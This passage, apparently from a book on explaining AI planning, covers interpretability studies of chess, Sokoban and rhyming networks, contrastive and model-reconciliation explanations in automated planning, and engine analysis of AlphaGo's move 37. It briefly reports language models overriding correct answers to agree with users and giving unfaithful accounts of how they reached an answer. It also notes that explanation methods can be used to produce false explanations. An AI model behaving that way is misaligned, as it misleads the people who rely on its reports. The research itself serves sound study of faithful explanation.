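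In other puzzles the right move appeared in the middle layers and then disappeared. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using much the same filters that gave 23,601 solved ones. They kept only puzzles in which the network, once given the correct first move, assigned each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, so it could evidently handle the winning line. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate, and 87.3% involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead. In 97% of cases, its value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

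The network's look-ahead was working on the forgotten puzzles, but something close to the output overrode it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles to check whether the middle layers had only been lucky. Luck was plausible because players built from those layers are weak, with ratings around 1,000 against about 2,270 for the full network, and tend to play checks and captures, which most of these puzzles call for. Overwriting the landing square of the player's next move again had an outsized effect, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again did serious damage in more than 10% of puzzles. Probes found the later move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward layer, the final stretch of computation before the output.

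The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was the cause. To measure it, they used human concepts such as king safety from Stockfish 8, the 2016 version whose evaluation people could read. The network's early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats, while the late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then steered the network by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activity to change its behaviour in a chosen direction. When they steered it to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

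That is good evidence that the preference contributes, but it doesn't isolate the cause. With the same steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than uncover answers that were already there. It made the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously got right. Sandmann and colleagues don't have a precise account of how the network implements the preference, and they ran these experiments on a single network, though they found forgotten puzzles in others too.

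Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns from the results of searches, so the training itself might have favoured the safe move. The researchers ruled this out by running that search on the forgotten puzzles, where it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The preference for the safe move was probably sensible in the games Leela trained on but harmful in rare positions. When the whole engine plays with search on and enough time, it usually finds the forgotten move.

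Finding a search inside a network therefore doesn't show that the search decided the output. Suppose Leela's network plays a quiet rook move in a forgotten puzzle, and somebody asks why it didn't play the winning sacrifice. A faithful answer would be that the network computed the mate but a habit of safe play outweighed it. It would be false to say that the network didn't see the mate, or that it calculated that the rook move was better. The faithful answer is short and easy to follow, but nobody could have given it without looking inside the network.

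The same caution applies when the output agrees with the search. Where look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the one weight in L12H12 displaced that move in only 29.9% of cases. In the others, the rest of the network was enough to keep it first. Anyone claiming that look-ahead produced a particular move should therefore ask for an intervention on that move rather than rely on results for the network in general.

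### A network that pushes boxes

Chess networks are large, and nobody has yet described Leela's look-ahead step by step. Researchers have come much closer with a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a figure pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The figure can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. One careless push can make the level impossible, so playing well requires planning the pushes in advance.

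The network uses a 2019 DeepMind design called DRC. It is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal activity forward from one step to the next. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times before every move. Each layer holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, that match the layout of the board. The network learned by trial and error from rewards alone, and its designers gave it no search program or model of the game. Yet it solves more levels when it has a few extra steps to process the opening position before moving, as one would expect of a system that plans.

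In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read from the network, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. When the readings were drawn on the board as arrows, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network's method resembles a search from both ends at once.

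To test whether the routes controlled behaviour, they built 200 levels in which the figure could walk a short or a long way, and another 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way. The network normally took the short way. They then added activity that meant "never go here" to squares along the short route, and activity that meant "go this way" to squares at the start of the long one. Doing this in the third layer made the figure take the long way in 98.8% of the walking levels and push the box the long way in 80.6% of the pushing levels. Random patterns of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The arrows therefore influenced the network's decisions as well as reflecting them, at least in these simple levels.

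Taufeeque and colleagues agreed in 2024 that the network has a plan and uses it. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed a box's planned direction in hard levels from the standard collection, the box followed the change in about half of the cases. But they doubted that the network searches. They found no sign that it kept several complete plans at once, and no number that rated a plan as a whole. The extra thinking time it needed on a level also did not rise with the amount of work a standard search program did on that level. They held this view with low confidence, which was sensible because a probe may miss something that the network represents in a form the probe wasn't designed to detect.

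They also explained some behaviour that had no purpose on the board. Early in a level, the figure sometimes walks in a circle, although every step reduces its reward. The plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable times elsewhere. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network had learned to pace to gain computing time. An answer explanation would not help somebody who asked why the figure walked left, because walking left achieves nothing in the puzzle.

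In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers worked out much of the network's method. They found that they didn't need probes to read the plan, because individual channels contain it. One of these "path channels" is active on the squares from which a box will move right, another on those from which it will move down, and so on. The rest of the method lies in the weights between the channels.

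1. The network marks a first step next to each box and each target.
2. Other weights, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, lengthen each marked path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They prefer to continue straight on and turn mainly when they can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase it, so that another route can take over.
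4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

This partly settles the disagreement. In one level, a box could reach its target by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared in the channels at the same time, and a slightly stronger signal for one soon shut off the other. When the researchers cut the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active. So the network does generate alternatives and choose between them, which the 2024 study had doubted. But it doesn't score each finished route by its total reward, as a textbook search would. The shorter route usually wins because it connects box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths. Saying that the network chose a route because it was shorter is therefore a good summary but can be wrong, since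 the mechanism favors whichever route connects first.

A person could follow this method in outline. They could draw arrows on squared paper from the boxes and targets, extend them, erase any that hit a wall, and keep the stronger of any two that clash. The method fits Michie's human window fairly well, because people can understand the steps and carry them out. The researchers also showed that they understood the method well enough to change it. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the plan-extension weights by 1.4.

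An actual run is harder to follow. On a 10-by-10 board, the network's 96 channels hold 9,600 numbers, which it updates three times before each move. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels. When they stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, so the account leaves out something the network uses. The researchers found the same features in four other copies they had trained separately, which suggests that the account isn't specific to one network. But the network has only about 1.3 million weights, and it plays a game on a grid and lays out its plan on the same grid. Leela's network is more than eighty times larger, and large language models are thousands of times larger than Leela's.

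The work also showed that a probe can predict quite well what a network will do and still point to the wrong place as the cause. Probes trained on this network relied partly on channels that only correlate with the plan. When researchers used the figure-movement probe to change the figure's next step, they succeeded in at most 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% when they changed the corresponding channels directly.

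### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, so a model writing a rhyming couplet might improvise until the end of the second line and then look for a rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

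The researchers studied the model through an approximate copy built from features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead, but this worked only if they intervened at the line break. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the inserted word. In one poem about moonlight, the whole line changed so that it ended on a meadow's "verdant green" instead of "the peaceful night".

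For the carrot couplet, "it had the word 'rabbit' ready and wrote towards it" is a faithful but partial explanation. It doesn't answer the contrastive question "why 'rabbit' rather than 'habit'?", because Lindsey and colleagues found that both candidates were active but did not show that the model tried out a line for each and compared them. The 70% figure is how often an inserted word took effect, not the share of rhymes the model plans. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their method missed it. They also say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

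Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although this takes no planning. They therefore count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to write that word later and to write something earlier that prepares for it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" needs to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a".

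They tested open models from the Qwen-3 family. Only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose inner workings they studied, reliably chose "an". Suppressing its "accountant" features made it do worse on such sentences, and strengthening the equivalent features in models that had failed often corrected their answers. In couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. They often represented a rhyme in advance, but unlike "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it didn't influence the words that came before it.

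### Larger models and longer plans

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows a wider gap between having information and using it. The paper studied rhyming couplets in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The replacement had almost no effect in the rest, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, even though from the probe results alone all of the large models appear to plan at the line break. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which remained available to them throughout the second.

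In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, control passed from that word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer. The patching figures come from five pairs of prompts, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so the exact rate is uncertain. The contrast with the other models is still clear enough. According to Ma and Rui, another study, *What's the plan?* (2026), used steering and found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters, like those other models, keep relying on the last word. An overseer who hears that researchers can read a model's plan from its activity should ask whether they have also changed the plan and seen the output change to match.

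The newest evidence on whether networks can compare whole courses of action, rather than just choose a rhyme, is mostly mathematical. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows how a transformer with $k$ layers can look for a path through a set of connected points by depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up to try another. The transformer looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 5 steps with five layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten, so each extra layer nearly doubles the distance. The paper also proves that ordinary training can reach this solution if the training examples spell out suitable intermediate steps. Large language models have far more than ten layers, so depth alone is no reason to assume that they can't search internally. But the proof doesn't show that they do, because it covers carefully chosen training data that most models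 never see. The paper also cites earlier tests by Saparov and He, in which language models reasoned greedily and struggled when a proof offered several ways to continue.

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and for these models search also takes place during training. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to the way Leela learns. For each training problem, the model samples several complete chains, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the steps of the successful chains more likely. The trained model may then go straight to a method that this search found, without trying any alternatives. If a user asks why it used that method and it replies, "I considered the options and this was the best," the reply could be roughly true of the model's training but false as an account of how it produced this answer.

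In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the search around the network could still find the sacrifice and correct the network's first guess, but sampled chains of thought have no such correction. If a model's habits keep it from ever sampling the right approach, training has nothing to reward, and the habits stay. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar overrides in language models that use no search, where a correct answer is readable in the middle layers but the late layers replace it, for instance to agree with the user. It is not yet known whether this also happens to solutions that a model has worked out step by step, as in mathematics.

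## Explaining a plan by comparing it with the one the user expected

Automated planning is the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The program starts from a model that lists the facts that hold at the beginning, the goal, and the available actions with their costs. People write this model, so nobody needs a probe to find out which facts the planner works from. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The facts that hold at one moment make up a state. A plan has to lead from the first state to one in which the goal holds. Its cost is the total cost of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less.

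Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The preconditions of the action "drive along the corridor" might be that the robot is at the pharmacy and the corridor is open. The action's effect is that the robot is at the ward and no longer at the pharmacy.

Planners find their plans by search, usually with a heuristic, but researchers in this field mostly explain the plan and the model, not the search. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) argues that people generally don't want the steps of the algorithm retold. It gives "Because it got me closer to the goal" as an example of an answer that only states the obvious. Quoting heuristic values is no better, since users don't know what the numbers measure. The paper argues that people who ask for an explanation want knowledge that they believe the system has and they lack. The first generation of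 expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, had the same problem. They explained a decision by displaying the rules that led to it, and *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) notes that this left out the system's goals and strategy.

Most of this field's work explains the answer rather than the search, partly for a technical reason. By convention, a planner's model describes what can happen, not how to search for a plan. Two planners that search quite differently can therefore produce the same plan from the same model, and anyone can check the plan against the model without knowing which planner produced it. In their survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) accordingly say that explanations of the algorithm are for the people who design and debug it, and explanations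 of the model are for users.

According to the survey, users need explanations because their model differs from the planner's, or because they have the same model but cannot work out what follows from it. Fox and colleagues give an example that fits the second case. A planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The change only mattered at the evening peak, but by then demand would have been too high to reconfigure the network. An operator could know every rule in the model and still not understand the early step until someone pointed out which later step it made possible.

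### Turning the question into a constraint

One way to help such a user is to show what would happen if the planner did what the user expected. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn the foil into a constraint. If the user asks why action A isn't in the plan, their program requires the plan to include A. The same planner then solves the altered problem, and a separate program checks the new plan against the original model. The user sees both plans side by side, with their costs and differences, and can add more constraints.

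In the running example, robots called Tom and Jerry move two pallets around a warehouse with six shelves. The original plan takes 20 minutes, and Jerry carries both pallets. A user might ask why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since Tom visits that pallet's shelf early on. If Tom must load it, the planner's new plan takes 23.5 minutes. A robot can't prepare a shelf while holding a pallet, so Tom has to prepare the destination shelf first and then come back for the pallet. Jerry has to wait while Tom occupies the shelf where Jerry must unload. The display shows only the two plans and how long each takes, so the user still has to work out the reason for the delay.

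The method covers seven kinds of question. Krarup and colleagues arrived at them by showing 15 people three planning scenarios and collecting 168 questions.

| Question about the plan | Times asked |
|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than not? | 75 |
| Why is A used at this point, rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why does A come before (or after) B, rather than the other way round? | 10 |
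| Why does A happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than a certain amount earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why does A not happen within a certain period? | 2 |

Krarup and colleagues count 151 of the 168 questions, or 90%, as contrastive, and conclude that questions about plans are nearly always contrastive. This slightly overstates the share, because the most common kind contrasts an action only with its own absence, as almost any why-question could be said to do. Only 35 questions contrasted one action with another.

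A planner can also satisfy a constraint without taking up the user's idea. To answer why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the planner produced a 23-minute plan in which he prepared the shelf, left it unused and carried on much as before. The researchers then required the action to contribute to the goal, and the planner produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again. Neither plan would help a user who had a sensible purpose in mind for that shelf. Fox and colleagues had foreseen a similar problem, that a planner made to take the user's action may simply undo it and return to its original plan.

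### Changing the user's model

Replanning is less helpful when the user has the facts wrong. Suppose the user of the hospital robot believes that the corridor is open and that the robot could use it to reach the ward at a cost of 4. The robot takes a detour that costs 7. If the user asks why it didn't use the corridor, the planner can add "use the corridor" as a constraint, but it will find no plan. The user then learns that the robot can't use the corridor, but not that the corridor is closed.

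Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, instead treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model. Let $M^R$ be the planner's model and $M^H$ the user's, each written as a set of statements such as "the corridor is open". $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and it is infinite if the plan doesn't work there. $C^*_M$ is the cost of the best plan in $M$. The planner has chosen a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in $M^R$. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of changes that turns $M^H$ into a new model $\hat{M}$, where every change brings the user's model closer to the planner's. The explanation is complete if

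$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

A complete explanation corrects the user's model so that the planner's plan is optimal in it. A minimally complete explanation does this with the fewest changes.

Suppose the hospital robot's map differs from the user's in three ways: the corridor is closed, a lift in another wing is out of order, and the charging point has moved. In the user's model, the detour is 3 units worse than the best route. Telling the user that the corridor is closed rules out the better route and makes the detour the best plan, so this correction alone is a minimally complete explanation. It can leave out the lift and the charging point. The user would need the same explanation whether the planner had examined 50 states or 12,000, and telling them the number would leave the corridor open in their model, where the detour would still look worse.

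Finding the smallest set of changes requires its own search. The program starts from the user's model, makes one change at a time, and tests after each change whether the plan is now optimal. Ten differences between the models give 1,024 possible sets of changes, so the order in which the program tries them matters.

Later information can also invalidate the smallest explanation. In an example from the 2017 paper, Fetch, a real robot, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The user knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm. "Driving requires a tucked arm" is the smallest complete explanation. But if the user later hears that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to lack a step, because the user still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Mentioning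 that at the start would have prevented the confusion. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can invalidate it, and such explanations are often longer.

When the user has a specific alternative in mind, an explanation can be shorter because it needs to rule out only that alternative. In the decision-support system RADAR-X (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020), the user enters a few actions in order, and the program looks for a small set of corrections that rules out every plan containing those actions. In the paper's example, a fire chief wants to send both small and big engines, and both to post on social media and to address the press. The planner's model rules out each pair. The program explains only that the post removes a precondition for addressing the press, since one impossibility is enough to refute the whole request. A chief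 who dropped the post and tried again would run into the problem with the engines, so RADAR-X can also list all the conflicting pairs or propose the plan closest to the one the chief asked for.

In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) set out the assumptions behind all of this: the planner's model is correct, the program has access to an approximation of the user's model, and neither model contains uncertainty. The first assumption matters most to an overseer. If the corridor reopened this morning and nobody updated the robot's map, "the corridor is closed" faithfully explains why the robot took the detour, but it is false. The explanation is still useful, because a user who has just walked down the corridor can correct the map.

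### When the planner stopped early

The method also assumes that the planner's plan is optimal in its own model. Suppose a planner runs out of time and returns a route that costs 12. Its map also contains a basement route that costs 10, which the search hadn't reached. The user believes that the basement is locked and that a corridor route that costs 8 is open. The planner explains that the corridor is closed, which is true, and the route that costs 12 becomes the best one in the user's corrected model. The explanation passes the completeness test, but the plan isn't the best one. The user accepts it as the best only because they still wrongly believe that the basement is locked.

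The 2017 definition excludes this case by requiring an optimal plan, but a planner that has stopped early can't determine whether its plan is optimal. Krarup and colleagues note that planners commonly return a valid plan rather than an optimal one, partly because time and memory are limited.

An honest answer therefore has to mention the search: "The corridor is closed. This is the lowest-cost route the planner found before its time ran out, and it had not ruled out better ones." If the planner has proved that no route can cost less than 9, it should report that too, so the user knows that the plan costs at most 3 more than the best one. These are process explanations, and more detail about the corridor cannot replace them. Fox and colleagues mention a question of this kind, whether ten more minutes would produce a significantly better plan, which cannot be answered from the model or the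 plan itself.

Replanning can expose the mistake. When a user asks "why not the basement?", the question adds a constraint that can steer the planner to the better route, which costs 10. But the second search may also stop early and return a basement route with a needless loop that costs 14. "Your way costs 14 and mine costs 12" would then be true of the two plans shown, but it would wrongly suggest that going through the basement is worse. Anyone who relies on such a comparison should ask whether both searches finished and, if they didn't, have them run for longer.

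Whether a plan is "best" also depends on the measure the planner used. According to Fox and colleagues, several planners for timed tasks could minimise a plan's duration in 2017, but almost none could minimise other measures such as total cost. A manager who wants to save fuel may therefore be looking at the quickest plan rather than the one that uses the least fuel.

### When there is no plan

The same difficulty arises when a planner finds no plan. The task may be impossible or the planner may have reached its limits, and the user can't tell which from the failure alone. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies tasks that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as driving a car whose speed varies. No program can decide for every such task whether a plan exists. Sarwar therefore tries to prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists.

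Even with a proof that a task is impossible, somebody has to turn it into reasons. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes several approaches. An excuse is a change to the starting facts that would make the task possible, such as "the robot could reach the ward if the fire door were unlocked". An abstraction is a simpler version of the task that is still impossible. If the robot can't reach the ward even ignoring the battery and the weight of the medicine, the user can disregard both and look at the doors. A certificate covers every state the robot could reach and lets a program check that the goal isn't among them. Certificates can be very complicated, and the survey recommends them for designers rather than users.

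Often each goal is achievable alone, but not all of them together. To address this, Eifler and colleagues (2020, covered in the survey) let users name properties they want a plan to have, then told them which other properties follow. For instance, every plan that delivers the medicine before noon might leave the laundry until the evening. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to more kinds of question, including why a task has no solution. Its explanations use two kinds of set. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one of them makes the others achievable. A minimal correction is a set of goals that the user could give up to make all the remaining goals achievable, with no goal given up unnecessarily.

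In their small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match both fall in the evening. The only minimal conflict is between dinner and the match, and dropping either one is a minimal correction. The answer to "Why can't I cook dinner?" is then that the parent would have to miss the match. This answer is justified only if the planner has proved that no plan includes both. If it merely failed to find such a plan, it should report that instead.

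### Uncertain worlds and uncertain users

In practice, the robot may not know whether the corridor is open. Suppose driving to the ward through the corridor costs 4 if it is open. If it is closed, the robot has to turn back and take the detour, at a total cost of 11. If the corridor is closed with probability $q$, trying it costs $4(1-q) + 11q$, or $4 + 7q$, on average. The detour always costs 7, so it is better whenever $q$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. A user who thinks the corridor is closed 20% of the time expects trying it to cost 5.4 on average, and will wonder why the robot took the detour. If the planner's estimate is 60%, the average is 8.2, and "The corridor is closed more often than not at this hour" is enough to explain the choice. If the corridor turns out to be open that day, the detour cost 3 more than the corridor would have, but this doesn't show that the explanation was wrong.

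The program may also be unsure what the user believes. Vasileiou and colleagues give each statement in the user's model a weight for how certain it is, and derive probabilities from the weights. They then look for an explanation that makes the planner's conclusion more probable to the user while contradicting as few of the user's existing beliefs as possible. Their tests on benchmark problems show that a computer can find such explanations, but not that people understand them.

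Another approach in the survey learns from people's reactions which information makes an action seem reasonable to them, without representing the user's beliefs. The survey warns that explanations chosen this way may satisfy users without being true. It also notes that two of its authors have shown how to produce false explanations by model reconciliation. False explanations are easier to guard against in planning than elsewhere, because the planner's model is written down and a program can check every statement in an explanation against it.

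Some users know the right facts but can't see what follows from them. The 2017 method assumes that, once corrected, the user can find the best plan as well as the planner can. That is reasonable when there are two routes to one ward. But with forty rooms and a dozen deliveries, a user could accept every fact on the list and still not know whether the plan was good. Such a user may get more from seeing one specific alternative and how it compares with the plan, or from a map that leaves out most of the building. However, that map may also leave out the fact that decided the plan.

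### What studies with users have found

In an empirical study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) set up a mock rescue in which a robot inside a damaged building has a newer map than its commander outside. They first asked people to play the robot and justify 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve people had no limit on length, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Another 10 were asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can produce the explanations the theory recommends, but apparently only when asked to be brief. Participants were also more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Several added their own notes, some comparing the plan's cost with that of an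 alternative.

Another 27 people then played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. However, all the robot's plans would have worked, so the study couldn't show whether people would have noticed a plan that would fail.

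When the robot's plan was already the best one on the commander's own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, although according to the theory they needed none. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners. This is the clearest sign in the study that explanations need to do more than correct a user's facts.

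A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the user expects, but here that led to much worse plans. The robot's own best plans had an average plan cost of 5.5 and took about 2.5 map corrections to explain. Plans that were optimal on the commander's map needed no corrections but had an average plan cost of 16. The two averages come from partly different maps, so their exact ratio means little.

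Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether people would ask about a specific alternative. They had 35 students choose a plan for a simple delivery task, then showed them a different plan from the system that relied on two facts the researchers had withheld. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 wanted to know why the system hadn't suggested their own plan, and 20 wanted to know why it had suggested its plan rather than any other. The second group received both missing facts at once, and 42% accepted the system's plan. Among those who asked about their own plan and received the facts one at a time, 83% accepted it. Corrections may well be easier to take in one at a time, but the participants chose their own question, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Accepting the plan also doesn't show that participants understood it.

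In the largest and most recent of these studies, Fouilhé and colleagues recruited 131 people online and gave them 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals, not all of which were possible. Each goal was worth points, and the highest achievable total was 27. Of the participants, 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers built from templates. The other 66 could ask in their own words. A language model translated their questions for the program that computed the conflicts, then put the program's results into ordinary language. There was no group without explanations because an earlier study had found conflict explanations more effective than none.

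The language-model group averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The language-model group asked half as many questions (an average of 11.4, compared with 22.8), although one question could trigger several queries to the program. They also rated the explanations as more helpful. Within that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but this may be because more determined people do both. In this one task, conversation made the explanations more pleasant to use but did not clearly improve the plans.

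The task contained 224 minimal conflicts, far more than anyone could read in 15 minutes, so the language model had to select and summarise. The researchers reviewed 100 questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether its summaries of the answers were correct, and a summary could name the wrong goal even if the program had computed every conflict exactly. A developer could catch at least some of these errors automatically by comparing the goals named in each summary with the conflicts the program returned.

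## Explaining a move from the recorded search

An explanation seldom needs to correct a chess or Go player's facts, because both players know the rules and see the whole board. Players want to know where the moves lead, and a game program can record what it finds out about this. Björnsson (2024) argues that programmers have mostly worked on playing strength and neglected explanation. Players have therefore developed their own ways of getting explanations from these programs, which they call engines.

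Players usually explain an engine's move by reading the score and the principal variation, then trying the move they had expected. Suppose Stockfish recommends a quiet king move, but the player wanted to take a pawn. When the player takes the pawn on the analysis board, the score drops by three and the new principal variation begins with a check that wins a rook. This explains why taking the pawn is worse, and anyone can verify it by playing through the line. But it may not be a process explanation, because Stockfish may have discarded the capture by a rule of thumb in its original search and found the check only because the player entered the capture.

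Trying a move works well when the punishment comes quickly, but strong players' mistakes usually do harm slowly, so they need another method. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who has studied AlphaZero's games, describes his approach in The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*. He found that DecodeChess, a service that turns Stockfish's output into words, mixed one very good insight with about fifty irrelevant ones. So he has engines play many games from the same position under different conditions, and looks for what the good results have in common. He might conclude that one side has to exchange queens. To test that, he could start 20 games with the exchange and 20 without it and compare the results.

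Sadler draws conclusions about the position, not about how the engine chose its move. He considers the search "way too deep" to explain and expects more from the evaluation, since Leela's network plays so well on its own. He also points out that players need ideas they can use at the board without an engine. World champion Magnus Carlsen's assistant once described finding an idea by reasoning that AlphaZero had liked one thing and might like another. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play that theme, but the idea could help Carlsen even if the assistant was wrong about AlphaZero.

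Go engines give some extra help with slow advantages. Besides the final score, KataGo estimates which player will own each intersection at the end of the game. Suppose it gives Black a 62% chance of winning after one move and 57% after another. The ownership estimates can show where the difference comes from. If Black's chance of owning each of ten intersections on the left side is 70% after the first move and 50% after the second, the player knows to look there. When each intersection counts as one point for its owner, a change of owner shifts the margin by two points, so the left side accounts for $10 \times 0.2 \times 2 = 4$ points of the difference in expected margin. These estimates are still a network's forecasts, and the player has to try out moves on the left side to learn how Black secures it.

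### Move 37

The best-known unexplained move in Go is AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, in March 2016. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side facing the centre. AlphaGo played it further from the edge than players normally do. Michael Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, recalled in the American Go E-Journal that it "really took me by surprise".

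AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose move 37, according to a Go player's account on Google Arts & Culture. This figure explains only why the move surprised people, though people often quote it as if it explained why AlphaGo played it. It came from a policy network that had learned to predict human moves and that AlphaGo used to decide which moves to examine. So the figure counted against move 37, and something else in the program must have outweighed it. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey argues that this was the value network, which had learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself.

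Bailey also asks whether the search might never have tried the move. KataGo's selection formula, given earlier, shows how this could nearly happen, although AlphaGo's version differed in detail. For an untried move with a prior of 0.0001, the second term is $1.1 \times 0.0001 \times \sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits to the position. This is only 0.011 after 10,000 visits, whereas the term for an untried move with a prior of 0.25 is 0.275 after one visit. KataGo's main developer reports that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a prior of about 0.25. The move is an obvious candidate for that network before any search, so it would be wrong to say that KataGo could find it only through a deep search.

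The explanations people gave were mostly about the board. Kierulf wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), on the day of the game, that move 37 made AlphaGo's earlier moves 15 and 29 work and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. That may well be a good answer explanation, but it isn't evidence that AlphaGo chose the move for that reason. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made another exchange first and then played the same move, which supports the move but doesn't show why AlphaGo chose it.

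Move 37 did not win the game by itself, as *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* points out. Expert commentators thought Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, while AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage for AlphaGo late in the game. At the time, people had no engine stronger than AlphaGo to settle who was ahead. In later engine analysis, move 37 hardly changed the evaluation and Lee's reply was fine.

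Official commentaries can mix the two kinds of explanation within a few lines. In its commentary on the fifth game, DeepMind's *Challenge Match* gives AlphaGo a 56% chance of winning at one point. Nearby, it uses an argument by the professional Nie Weiping, who mentally removed four stones of each colour, to show that AlphaGo's judgement of an opening was correct. A reader can tell the two apart by asking which statements the program's log would contain. It would include the 56% but not Nie's argument. For move 37, the log could contain the prior, the visits and the values, but "it made move 15 work" is a human interpretation.

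### Questions put to a search tree

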